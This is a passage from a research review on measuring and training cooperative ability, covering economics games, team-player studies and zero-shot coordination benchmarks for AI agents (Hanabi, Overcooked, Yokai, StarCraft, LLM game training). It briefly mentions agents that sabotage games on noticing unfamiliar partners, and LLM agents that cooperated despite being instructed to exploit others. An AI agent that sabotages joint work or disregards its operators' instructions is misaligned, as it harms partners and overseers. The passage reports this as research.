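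In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) showed how much the situation matters. In three experiments with 440 people in total, they made the dictator game more and more like a real request for donations. A few days after the game, participants left the laboratory with €15 in cash and crossed a square where an assistant was collecting for charity.

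| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Standard game, money goes to another participant | 0.21 |
| Money goes to a charity | 0.18 |
| As above, and participants earn the money first | 0.58 |
| As above, and an assistant asks in person | 0.65 |

The last version predicts donations very well, but it is almost the same task as the donation itself, with a similar charity and another assistant holding a bucket. The changes did not improve predictions of whether participants later looked at information about volunteering, which is a different behaviour. The added accuracy therefore came with a loss of generality, and making a cooperative game for AI agents more realistic may have the same effect.

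*Lab Measures of Other-Regarding Preferences Can Predict Some Related on-the-Job Behaviour* (2015) reports that a laboratory game measuring costly cooperation predicts some related behaviour at work.

It is also unclear what the games ought to predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 linked their games to some real setting. The most common category, social and household interactions, appeared in only 32% of those 34 papers, and group and team dynamics appeared in 9%. Without an agreed list of settings the games should predict behavior in, researchers can dismiss a failed prediction as irrelevant and find an analogy for any successful one. Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network is supposed to prevent this problem.

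### Team players

None of this research measures ability, because dictators need no skill to give money away. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, looked for people who make their teams better than the members' skills would predict. Their experiment had five steps:

1. Participants took tests alone. They memorised words, images and stories, searched for the maximum of an unknown function, and solved visual puzzles. They also took a personality test and the eyes test of social sensitivity described earlier.
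2. The researchers ranked the people in each session by their solo scores, divided them into a stronger, a middle and a weaker third, and randomly formed teams with one member from each. Everyone was due to work in four teams, two on each of two visits.
3. The teams did new versions of the three tasks. For each task, the researchers predicted the team's score from its members' solo scores on that task.
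4. They subtracted the prediction from the actual score and averaged the difference over the three tasks.
5. They averaged these differences over all of a person's teams. A high average means that teams tended to beat their predictions when this person was in them.

The final sample had 255 people in 343 teams. A person one standard deviation above average as a team player raised the team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of being equally far above average in the task itself. Weidmann and Deming simulated 5,000 random allocations of people to teams, and fewer than 3% produced differences between individuals as large as the real ones.

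The team-player index correlated at 0.045 with IQ and at 0.156 with the eyes test, a difference small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. It was not significantly related to gender, age, education or personality. The correlation with IQ was low partly because the researchers measured IQ with the visual puzzle test, and had already used those scores to predict how teams would do on the puzzles. Without adjustment for skill, a person's effect on teams correlated with IQ at 0.374. Intelligent people did help their teams, but mostly by being good at the tasks.

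If teams' skill-adjusted scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a plausible value for an average of three tasks, then four teams per person would give the index a reliability of only about 0.22. Reaching 0.80 would take about 56 teams per person. So the experiment is much better at showing that team players exist than at identifying them. The same noise would also weaken the index's correlation with the eyes test, which would rise from the observed 0.156 to about 0.33 (0.156/√0.22) if the index were measured perfectly.

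Weidmann and Deming tested whether the index predicts performance on a different task by having 85 teams crack a code. Teams whose average index was one standard deviation higher scored 0.145 standard deviations better, but this planned test was not statistically significant (p = 0.185). A comparison of teams with and without at least one strong team player was significant (p = 0.041), but it was one of several alternative analyses. The index also appears to include the same teams' results on the other three tasks that day, which would bias the test towards a positive result. The evidence that being a team player is a general ability is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is stable across partners.

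Being a good team player may not be purely an ability either. In the memory task, most teams gave each member different material to learn, so teammates could not help each other with the answers. People still did better when their teammates had high scores on the eyes test. Teams with a strong team player were also less likely to rush the puzzles (5% against 13%). Weidmann and Deming suggest that team players get others to try harder. They did not pay teams for good performance, so effort could vary a lot. They found no evidence that socially skilled groups were better at giving members the parts that suited them most. If motivation explains most of the effect, it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a team of AI agents.

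### Working with an AI partner

People's ability to solve problems alone also differs from their ability to solve them with a partner when the partner is a language model. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI help. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions. In the simplest of these models, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))). Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and found that the two were statistically distinguishable.

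OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People who solved problems well alone still did best overall, but weaker solvers gained most. Skill at inferring what others know and think predicted success with AI but not success alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that moment-to-moment changes in how well people took the AI's perspective affected the quality of its answers.

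This agrees with the team-player results. In both studies, people who scored higher on a measure of understanding others tended to do better in joint work than their solo skill predicted. But two chatbots are a narrow range of partners. Someone may work well with them because of habits that suit chatbots, such as spelling out every detail, which might annoy a human colleague.

### Rotating AI agents through teams

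Weidmann and Deming's design suits AI agents because it separates an agent's own contribution from its solo skill and its luck with partners. In the invented example below, four agents have played a cooperative game in every possible pair. Each number is the pair's score minus the score predicted from its members' solo tests.

| Agent | With A | With B | With C | With D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
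| A | – | 6 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 6 | – | −1 | −3 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | −1 | – | −2 | −0.67 |
| D | −1 | −3 | −2 | – | −2 |

If A had played only with B, both would get equal credit for the 6 extra points. Rotation shows that A also does better than B with the other two partners. The averages understate the differences, because A is the only agent that never has A as a partner. With *n* agents, multiplying by (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 2) corrects this and here gives contributions of 3, 1, −1 and −3. A and B should then score 4 together. They score 6, so the other 2 points come from how well they suit each other.

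Measuring only the whole team cannot provide this breakdown. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten language-model agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Giving them personas and telling them to think about what the others might do made their guesses complement each other better. This is evidence about how to prompt a group, but it doesn't identify agents that would improve other groups.

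In Weidmann and Deming's experiment, 41% of the teams included people who had already worked together. AI agents can join any number of teams without remembering earlier ones. Researchers can therefore estimate each agent's contribution in one set of games and check whether that estimate predicts the results of different games with new partners. The human experiment had only one extra task and 85 teams for that test.

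## Training experiments: transfer to new partners

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning routinely pair agents with different partners, though usually within one game. Several training methods now make agents better at cooperating with new partners, but it is harder to tell whether these agents have learned to cooperate in general.

### How private conventions arise

Private codes like the colour hints described earlier arise because self-play rewards two agents for following the same code, whatever it is. Suppose that early in training, a Hanabi player happens to hint "blue" slightly more often when its partner's leftmost card is playable. The partner then scores more by playing that card after a blue hint, which makes the hint more useful to the first player. The two habits reinforce each other until "blue" means "play your leftmost card". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance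 Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives this code as an example of a typical self-play trick. "Yellow" would have worked just as well, so a second pair that starts from different random numbers may learn a different code.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found two agents that gave the same colour hint different meanings. One used it to mean "discard your first card", while the other took it to mean "play your second card". Playing a card that doesn't fit on a stack counts as a mistake.

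A cross-play matrix shows how common such clashes are. Researchers train several agents separately, then pair each agent with itself and with every other agent. The cell in row *i* and column *j* gives the average score when agent *i* plays first and agent *j* second, so the diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells the cross-play scores. Hu and colleagues did this for 12 agents trained with SAD, a strong self-play method, and had each pair play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with themselves and 2.52 with each other. The high self-play scores show that the agents were not simply bad at Hanabi.

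### Other-play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they earn 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point with their training partner. With a stranger trained the same way, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 if everyone pulled the tenth lever, because it is the only one that strangers can tell apart from the rest.

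Other-play leads agents to this choice by using the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In Hanabi, any swap of colours is a symmetry. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each game, the training program draws a random relabelling for each player, so one player's red cards may look blue to the other.
2. The agents play the game and learn from the score, as in self-play.
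3. The program draws new relabellings for the next game.

A code that relies on "blue" now fails, because the partner may see the hint as green. Self-play looks for the policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected score J(π¹, π²), while other-play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ.

Other-play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left its self-play score almost unchanged. The cross-play score reached 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which of their own cards were playable. The prediction task alone raised it to 17.65, so it helped at least as much as other-play did. Other-play removes only the codes that distinguish between colours. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are swapped.

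Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Three mistakes ended 45% of the games with the other-play agent and 85% of those with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = 0.004). The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so scores with such agents can be a poor guide to how well an agent will play with unfamiliar people.

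Agents from one program might work well together only because they share its technical details. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using 22 versions of an other-play program for Yokai, another cooperative card game. Half of the versions produced agents too weak to use. In the other half, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, so technical details mattered little, at least for this method and game. However, all the agents had learned by other-play, so the test did not include partners who learned in other ways, as people do.

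### Training with varied partners

Population methods expose an agent to many partners during training. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) introduced the best-known one, fictitious co-play, for Overcooked. Several agents learn by self-play from different random starting points. The researcher saves copies of each at several stages, so that the population also includes beginners and half-trained players. A new agent then learns to get the best score with these fixed partners. In tests with people, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

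A population of self-play agents may still contain many that play alike. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes CoMeDi as a way to generate diverse partners. CoMeDi looks for policies that score badly with each other, and it guards against agents that sabotage the game whenever they notice an unfamiliar partner. In the Overcooked study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people averaged 3.25 points with an expert human partner. CoMeDi was the only method to exceed this average, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

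Fictitious co-play did less well in Hanabi. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with 144 partners (four saved copies of each of 36 agents). They tested it with bots that learned to imitate human play from over 100,000 games and then improved by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style. The agent averaged 14.01 points in two-player games, about the same as other-play (13.91). Off-belief learning, which trains agents not to read private codes into a partner's past moves, reached 21.04 without any human data. The researchers trained only one fictitious co-play agent, so a larger population or another run might have scored higher.

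### Does Overcooked require coordination?

The difference between the two games may come from Overcooked itself. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents often fail in Overcooked because a new partner leads them into situations they have never seen, even when the two have compatible plans. For example, an agent may freeze because its partner has put a plate on an unusual counter.

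To test this, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play but started their games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. The agents still never trained with each other, so they could not agree on a code. The table gives self-play scores first and cross-play scores second.

| Kitchen layout | Ordinary self-play | Self-play with varied starts |
|---|---|---|
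| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In the first two kitchens, agents that had not trained together cooperated almost perfectly, even after ordinary self-play. In Forced Coordination, training from varied starting states removed nearly all of the gap between familiar and new partners. This would also explain why population training works so well in Overcooked, since varied partners lead an agent into varied situations. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination.

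In defence of the benchmark, varied starts still left gaps of 71 and 44 points in the last two kitchens. The starting situations also came from games between the same ten agents that later met in the test, so the agents had already seen the results of their future partners' habits. This may exaggerate how much of the problem was unfamiliarity. And people do put plates in odd places, so an agent that can't cope with this is a bad partner whatever the cause. But coping with odd plates takes general robustness, and a high score in Cramped Room is very weak evidence that an agent can coordinate with strangers.

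In Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game, often only one cook can see which recipe to make, and wrong dishes lose points. Three of its kitchens pose different problems. In the first, the informed cook can give up points to show the other the recipe. In the second, the cooks have to agree on signals during play, and only successful deliveries show them whether they understood each other. In the third, a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot. The last row comes from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote programs to play the game. Self-play scores are again listed first.

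| Method | Pay to show the recipe | Agree on signals | Infer from ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 | 200 / 196 |

Varied starts still help a lot in the third kitchen but leave very large gaps in the other two. These kitchens require coordination, and the older methods mostly failed to coordinate.

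### Adapting during play

An agent can also learn about its partner while they play, as in the left-right game described earlier, and this is the usual approach in ad hoc teamwork. A classic method gives the agent a list of partner types and updates the probability of each after every move. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) used two test partners that could serve as such types, one that mostly signals playable cards by number and another that mostly signals them by colour. Suppose an agent considers both types equally likely, and each gives its usual kind of hint 80% of the time. After one colour hint, the probability that the partner is the colour type is 80%. After two, it is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%, and the agent can interpret later hints accordingly.

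This method works only if the real partner resembles a type on the list. The second kitchen in the table is harder because the cooks have to create a code together. Chirra and colleagues gave each language model two hours to write a program, test it with copies of itself and revise it. They told the model that its program would have to work with programs from other sessions, but never showed it any. The 172 points in the table are the average score when programs from six separate sessions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were paired with each other.

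There is good evidence that the programs adapt to their partners. Their code contains routines that detect when a partner departs from a convention and then establish a new one. Programs by different companies' models also worked together, and their cross-play scores exceeded those of every older method that Chirra and colleagues compared. Some of the coordination may not come from adaptation, however, because programs by the same model might use the same signals from the start, and different companies' models may also tend to choose some of the same signals.

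Nearly all of this work measures agents' ability to cooperate rather than their willingness to. As *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out, most studies of ad hoc teamwork give every teammate the same reward, so agents never have to decide whether to give up some of their own reward to help a teammate.

### Hanabi in 2025 and 2026

Two-player Hanabi is now almost solved on the usual test, cross-play between agents trained by the same method. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) achieved this with ordinary self-play and an unusually large bonus for unpredictable moves, which discourages agents from committing to one of several equivalent codes. The paper also proves that, in an idealised form of learning, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy.

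Chirra and colleagues compared such agents with programs written by language models. The unfamiliar partners were the bots based on human games and a bot that hobbyists wrote to follow the H-group conventions, which many online players use. In this study, a team that makes three mistakes scores zero, whereas Hu and colleagues let people keep their points.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Human-like bots | Hobbyists' bot |
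|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with large bonus | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Fable's programs | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Fable's programs, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by those programs | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The large bonus raised cross-play from 15.6 to 24.4 but did not improve play with the human-like bots at all. The agents had learned shared conventions that those bots don't follow. So agents can score almost perfectly in cross-play with each other and still cooperate poorly with partners outside that group.

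Fable's programs scored lower in self-play, but their scores fell little when they were paired with the human-like bots. A description of the H-group conventions raised their score with the hobbyists' bot from 14.9 to 20.3, so they had been held back partly by not knowing those conventions. For the last row, Chirra and colleagues trained a network by self-play and also rewarded it for choosing the same moves as one of these programs. The network scored higher with the hobbyists' bot than that bot scores with itself (21.05). All these partners were bots, so the results still need to be confirmed with people.

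Language models that choose each move directly have done worse. In two-player games with human-like bots, DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when it was given the conventions (Dizdarević and colleagues). Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 for the same model in self-play, but they let losing teams keep their points, so the change of partner doesn't explain the whole difference. The best models tested by Ramesh and colleagues averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score roughly 18 to 23.

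AI agents can fail to coordinate with new partners even in a much simpler game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can either signal with a lamp, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to show the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Nothing determines what the lamp means, so players who are strangers should show the animal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro instead used "on" for cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read "on" as dog, and each justified its choice as the usual or natural one.

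Stronger models are not reliably better at this game. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe solution, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol shows the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 does. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that averaged 129 points in cross-play in the kitchen where a cook can give up points to show the recipe. Gessler and colleagues designed that kitchen as an extended version of the lamp game. So the same model can fail or succeed at much the same problem, depending on whether it chooses moves directly or has time to write and test a program.

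### New partners and new games

An agent that cooperates well with strangers in Hanabi may be unable to play Overcooked, because each network in these experiments learned a single game and each program plays only the game it was written for. The training methods do not transfer reliably between games either. Self-play with a large bonus scored 24.4 in Hanabi cross-play but only 4.1 in the nine-card version of Yokai, where programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3. Forkel and colleagues found that a bonus large enough to make all Yokai agents agree made them play extremely badly. Other-play requires a list of symmetries for each game, and in Overcooked the list changes with the kitchen layout.

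Researchers therefore have to report generality across partners separately from generality across games. Suppose one agent gets 90% of the possible points with new partners in a familiar game and 10% with familiar partners in a new game, while another gets 50% in both tests. Both average 50%, but only the first is a good choice for playing the familiar game with new partners.

The coding experiments allow a rough check across games if we treat the language model, rather than each program, as the agent. The table gives the average cross-play scores between programs written by the same model, without the H-group conventions.

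| Model | Overcooked, six new kitchens | Yokai, nine cards | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 159 | 4.7 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 156 | 5.6 | 19.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 170 | 7.3 | 19.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 176 | 7.0 | 19.5 |

Astra and Fable lead clearly in Yokai and by less in Overcooked, while the top three are nearly equal in Hanabi. A general cooperative ability would produce this pattern, but four models are a small sample. Astra and Fable may also just be better programmers, since Chirra and colleagues found that more capable models also wrote better programs when the only goal was a high self-play score. Having the same models write programs for one-player games would help separate the two explanations.

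## Training experiments: transfer to new games

The agents in the previous section played with new partners, but only in the game they had trained on. A general cooperative ability should also help in games an agent has never played. Researchers test for this transfer by training agents on one set of games and scoring them on others.

How much a success means depends on how different the new game is. The experiments cover four distances, from nearest to farthest:

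| What is new | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Rules, goal, actions, number of players | A kitchen with the pots in other places |
| Team size | Rules, goal, most actions | Four soldiers instead of three |
| Rules | Setting and form of the moves | A stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma |
| Domain | Little besides the language or controls | Trading food instead of voting in a dilemma |

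### New layouts

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained Overcooked agents by self-play but kept changing the kitchen. They call this cross-environment cooperation, or CEC. A program builds each kitchen in five steps:

1. It takes the walls of one of the five standard Overcooked kitchens and removes everything else.
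2. It places a pot, a pile of onions, a pile of plates and a delivery point where a cook can reach them, then adds a second set wherever there is room.
3. It places the two cooks, one in each half if a wall divides the kitchen.
4. It rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees half of the time.
5. It starts again if the objects are where they would be in a kitchen reserved for testing.

The program can produce about 10^17 different kitchens. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps and had a memory of the game so far. Without this memory, agents failed to learn.

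Jha and colleagues compared CEC with three methods that train agents in a single kitchen for the same number of steps: ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which one player makes some random moves and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions. In the five standard kitchens, CEC agents averaged 130.5 points in cross-play, more than agents trained by any of the other methods, even though those agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the agents trained by fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero every time.

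Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in each of two difficult kitchens. According to *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), cooks in Coordination Ring must avoid blocking each other, and cooks in Counter Circuit do best by passing onions across the middle counter. People scored higher with CEC agents than with fictitious co-play agents (p < 0.001), but lower than with E3T agents, which had trained in the same kitchen they were tested in. People still rated CEC agents the most adaptive and least frustrating partners, and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents move out of people's way even when this lowers the score.

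CEC agents became less general after another 100 million steps of training in one standard kitchen. They did better in that kitchen, but their average in the 100 generated kitchens fell to 41.7. Combining CEC with E3T to vary both kitchens and partners reduced the score in the standard kitchens from 130.5 to 28.2. Jha and colleagues think that this combination may need larger networks and longer training.

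They conclude that varied kitchens teach agents general norms of cooperation. But only the layout and starting positions varied, while the recipe, the rewards and the six possible actions were the same in every kitchen. The test kitchens also resembled the training kitchens. Five of them were the standard kitchens, and the generator reuses the walls of those five, so about one training kitchen in ten had the same walls, in the same orientation, as any given one of them. The 100 other test kitchens came from the same generator as the training kitchens.

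The improvement with new partners may also have a simpler explanation, which is that training in varied kitchens leaves fewer situations unfamiliar to the agent. Gessler and colleagues showed that many failures in Overcooked occur because a partner leads an agent into an unfamiliar situation. In Counter Circuit, agents trained by ordinary self-play followed a fixed route around the counter, while CEC agents used the floor more evenly. The result is good evidence that agents can learn to cook with strangers in rearranged kitchens, but it only weakly supports the existence of an ability that extends beyond Overcooked.

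*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) used 6,000 generated kitchens and tested agents in five unseen ones, paired with a program that imitates people. Selecting training kitchens by the agents' score worked better than selecting them by regret. Jha and colleagues report that agents in an earlier study by Ruhdorfer and co-workers did poorly with new partners in unseen kitchens. The generator in that study could also produce unsolvable kitchens.

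### Conventions that work in every layout

Changing the layout prevents agents from relying on a rule such as "go to the square in the top left corner", but they can still rely on a rule that makes sense in every layout. Two small games show the difference.

In Jha and colleagues' game, two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. CEC agents, which had trained with the squares in random positions, scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955 with new partners on a layout withheld from training. When the researchers added two pink squares that also earned points, the score fell to 0.404.

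In the other game, two agents have to meet at either of two goals. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that CEC agents did well when the goals moved but worse with new partners. The likely reason in both games is that the agents can settle on a convention that works in every layout. In the first game, one pair may always choose green and another pink. In the second, one pair may always meet at the upper goal and another at the left one.

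Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the partners too. They trained six agents by self-play across many layouts and saved copies of each from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with all of these copies across many layouts, and also trained it to predict the next state of the game. With new partners and new goal positions, the new agent scored about twice as much as CEC agents. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores in Overcooked, which may explain why the combination with E3T had failed.

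The new agents also did best in a test with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens whose exact layouts the agents had never seen. The test included CEC and four methods whose agents had trained in those kitchens. It did not include E3T, which had done better than CEC with people in the earlier experiment, so it is unclear whether the new agents are the best partners for people in these kitchens.

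### New team sizes

Most research on transfer to new team sizes uses small battles from the video game StarCraft. Each agent controls one unit, such as a marine, and the team fights enemies that follow the game's built-in rules. An ordinary network expects a fixed number of inputs, so adding a teammate can make it unusable even if the best strategy stays the same. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from how the network represents the team rather than from cooperation.

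Many of the tests are close to the training tasks. *Hybrid Training for Enhanced Multi-task Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents in battles of 3 marines against 3, 5 against 6, and 9 against 10. The unseen battles include 4 against 4 and 7 against 8, which are between the training sizes. *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) also trains on three battles from each set and tests on the rest. *MaskMA* (2023) uses a wider range of tests, training on 11 maps and testing on up to 60 with different combinations and numbers of units.

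Training on more battles tends to improve transfer. *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Shared Layers are Universal Cognition of Multi-Agent Coordination* (2023) found that networks trained on three battles transferred better than networks trained on one. In one new battle, however, the earlier training did not improve final performance. The researchers concluded that what the network had learned applied to only some battles.

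*Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) calls what carries over "cooperation knowledge", but much of it may be knowledge of combat. According to *MaskMA*, agents win by concentrating fire on one enemy, taking turns to fire, positioning themselves well and kiting (shooting while retreating). Concentrating fire requires teammates to choose the same target, but a marine can kite alone. All the teammates come from the same training, so these experiments don't test cooperation with unfamiliar teammates.

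A high score after transfer can mislead even when the game stays the same. *SMAClite* (2023) trained agents in a lightweight copy of the StarCraft battles and then tested them in the original. In every battle, agents from late in training scored higher in the original than agents from the start, sometimes two or three times as high. But in one battle, agents from the start of training already came close to the maximum of 20 points, so a high score there would be almost no evidence of learned cooperation.

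Hanabi is a better test because adding players changes who can give hints to whom. Ramesh and colleagues note that specialised agents score over 20 points in two-player cross-play but about 15 with five players. R3D2, an agent that reads the game state as text, can adapt to other team sizes. It scores at least 20 in self-play with two to four players and about 18 with five.

### New rules

Changing a game's rules shows what an agent has learned better than changing its layout, because new rules can make the old behaviour wrong. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. One version lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner who had just cooperated. Another, the utilitarian version, received the sum of both players' payoffs as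 its reward.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games, including the stag hunt and Chicken, against a partner that moved at random. In every game, the version with the penalty almost never defected after its partner cooperated. It mostly defected after its partner defected. So its rule carried over, but the rule is little more than copying the partner's last move, which an agent can do in any two-option game without understanding the payoffs.

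The utilitarian version almost always cooperated. It did badly in a game where both players are better off if both choose the move labelled defection, even though its training reward would have favoured that move. It seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the joint payoff.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. In training, "action1" meant cooperation and "action2" meant defection. The model's behaviour changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped these labels. Their main test used the new labels "action3" and "action4", but cooperation still had the lower number. The fine-tuned models even tended to show a similar pattern of choices on some unrelated prompts with no payoffs. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be a habit of choosing certain labels. *MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove generalization.

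These experiments concern disposition more than ability, which Hanabi can test. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by self-play on different games. They then scored the models on Mini Hanabi, a reduced version of the game, and Simple Hanabi, a harder version that none of the models had trained on.

| Trained on | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi |
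|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 50.5 | 29.8 |
| Kuhn poker (a very small poker game) | 45.0 | 29.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 33.9 |

Training on Mini Hanabi gave the best score on Simple Hanabi, but that score was only about 4 points higher than the score from training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no cooperation. The tic-tac-toe model's score on Mini Hanabi also rose steadily during training. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to general skills such as planning over several turns. Learning to write valid moves may also have helped, because in training an invalid move ended the game with a penalty of 10, while the largest possible reward from the game itself was 4.

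Training on one game can also make an agent worse at others. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert instead of through self-play, it scored zero on all five other games, including both versions of Hanabi. They describe this as a collapse of its strategy, but zeros on all five games could also mean that the model had stopped producing usable moves.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had language-model agents play a series of increasingly complex games to prepare them for a repeated public goods game in which players could punish each other. This practice reduced their payoffs in that game by 27.4%. In a four-player stag hunt, letting agents send a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. Communication therefore helped more than practice in related games, although the two results come from different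 games.

### New domains

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members discuss each round and then vote. They took the training examples from a larger model, Kimi-K2, and kept only those in which the agent chose to cooperate and gave principled reasons, whatever the other team had done. Adding one trained agent to a team of four untrained ones raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% in versions of the game with new background stories.

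They then moved the model to Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents gather sugar and spice, trade in pairs, and starve if they run out of either. Trading poses its own dilemma because an agent can agree to a deal and then not deliver. They ran one population of only trained agents and another of only untrained ones, and instructed all 200 agents to exploit others.

| | Untrained | Trained |
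|---|---|---|
| Interactions ending in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age instead of starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan (time steps) | 44.3 | 72.4 |

This is good evidence that a disposition can carry over to a very different setting, but much weaker evidence of cooperative ability. The trained model may have traded more because it had learned to cooperate regardless of its instructions or partner, which works well when everyone else does the same. Testing the trained agents in a mixed population would show whether they can protect themselves from exploiters. The agents also had to write their trade offers in a strict format, so better formatting could explain part of the difference.

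*Pedagogical Games* reports that language models trained only on numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated environments. The reduction occurred after training on repeated public goods games but not on two-player reciprocity games, and only when the difficulty of the games suited the model. The choice of training game thus seems to matter a lot, although avoiding harm is not the same as cooperating.

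Ramesh and colleagues studied whether ability transfers between games by training Qwen3-4B on Hanabi positions, with another language model's ratings of the possible moves as the reward. They then tested it in the group guessing game described earlier, in which ten agents have to reach a hidden total. It won 73.0% and 71.5% of games in two sets of 200, compared with 61.0% and 60.5% before training, a gain too large to attribute to chance.

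But the model also improved on tasks it did alone. Its accuracy on questions about the order of events rose from 37.2% to 43.6% for the longest texts, and it became slightly better at following instructions. The guessing game requires keeping track of feedback over as many as 50 rounds, so a better memory for events might explain the gain in that game without any improvement in cooperation. The model was also trained on separate decisions about single moves, without a live partner.

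Yuan and colleagues put their models into two systems in which several agents answer mathematics and science questions together, by debating in one and collaborating in the other. The table shows the percentage-point gain in average accuracy over the original model.

| Trained on | Working alone | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
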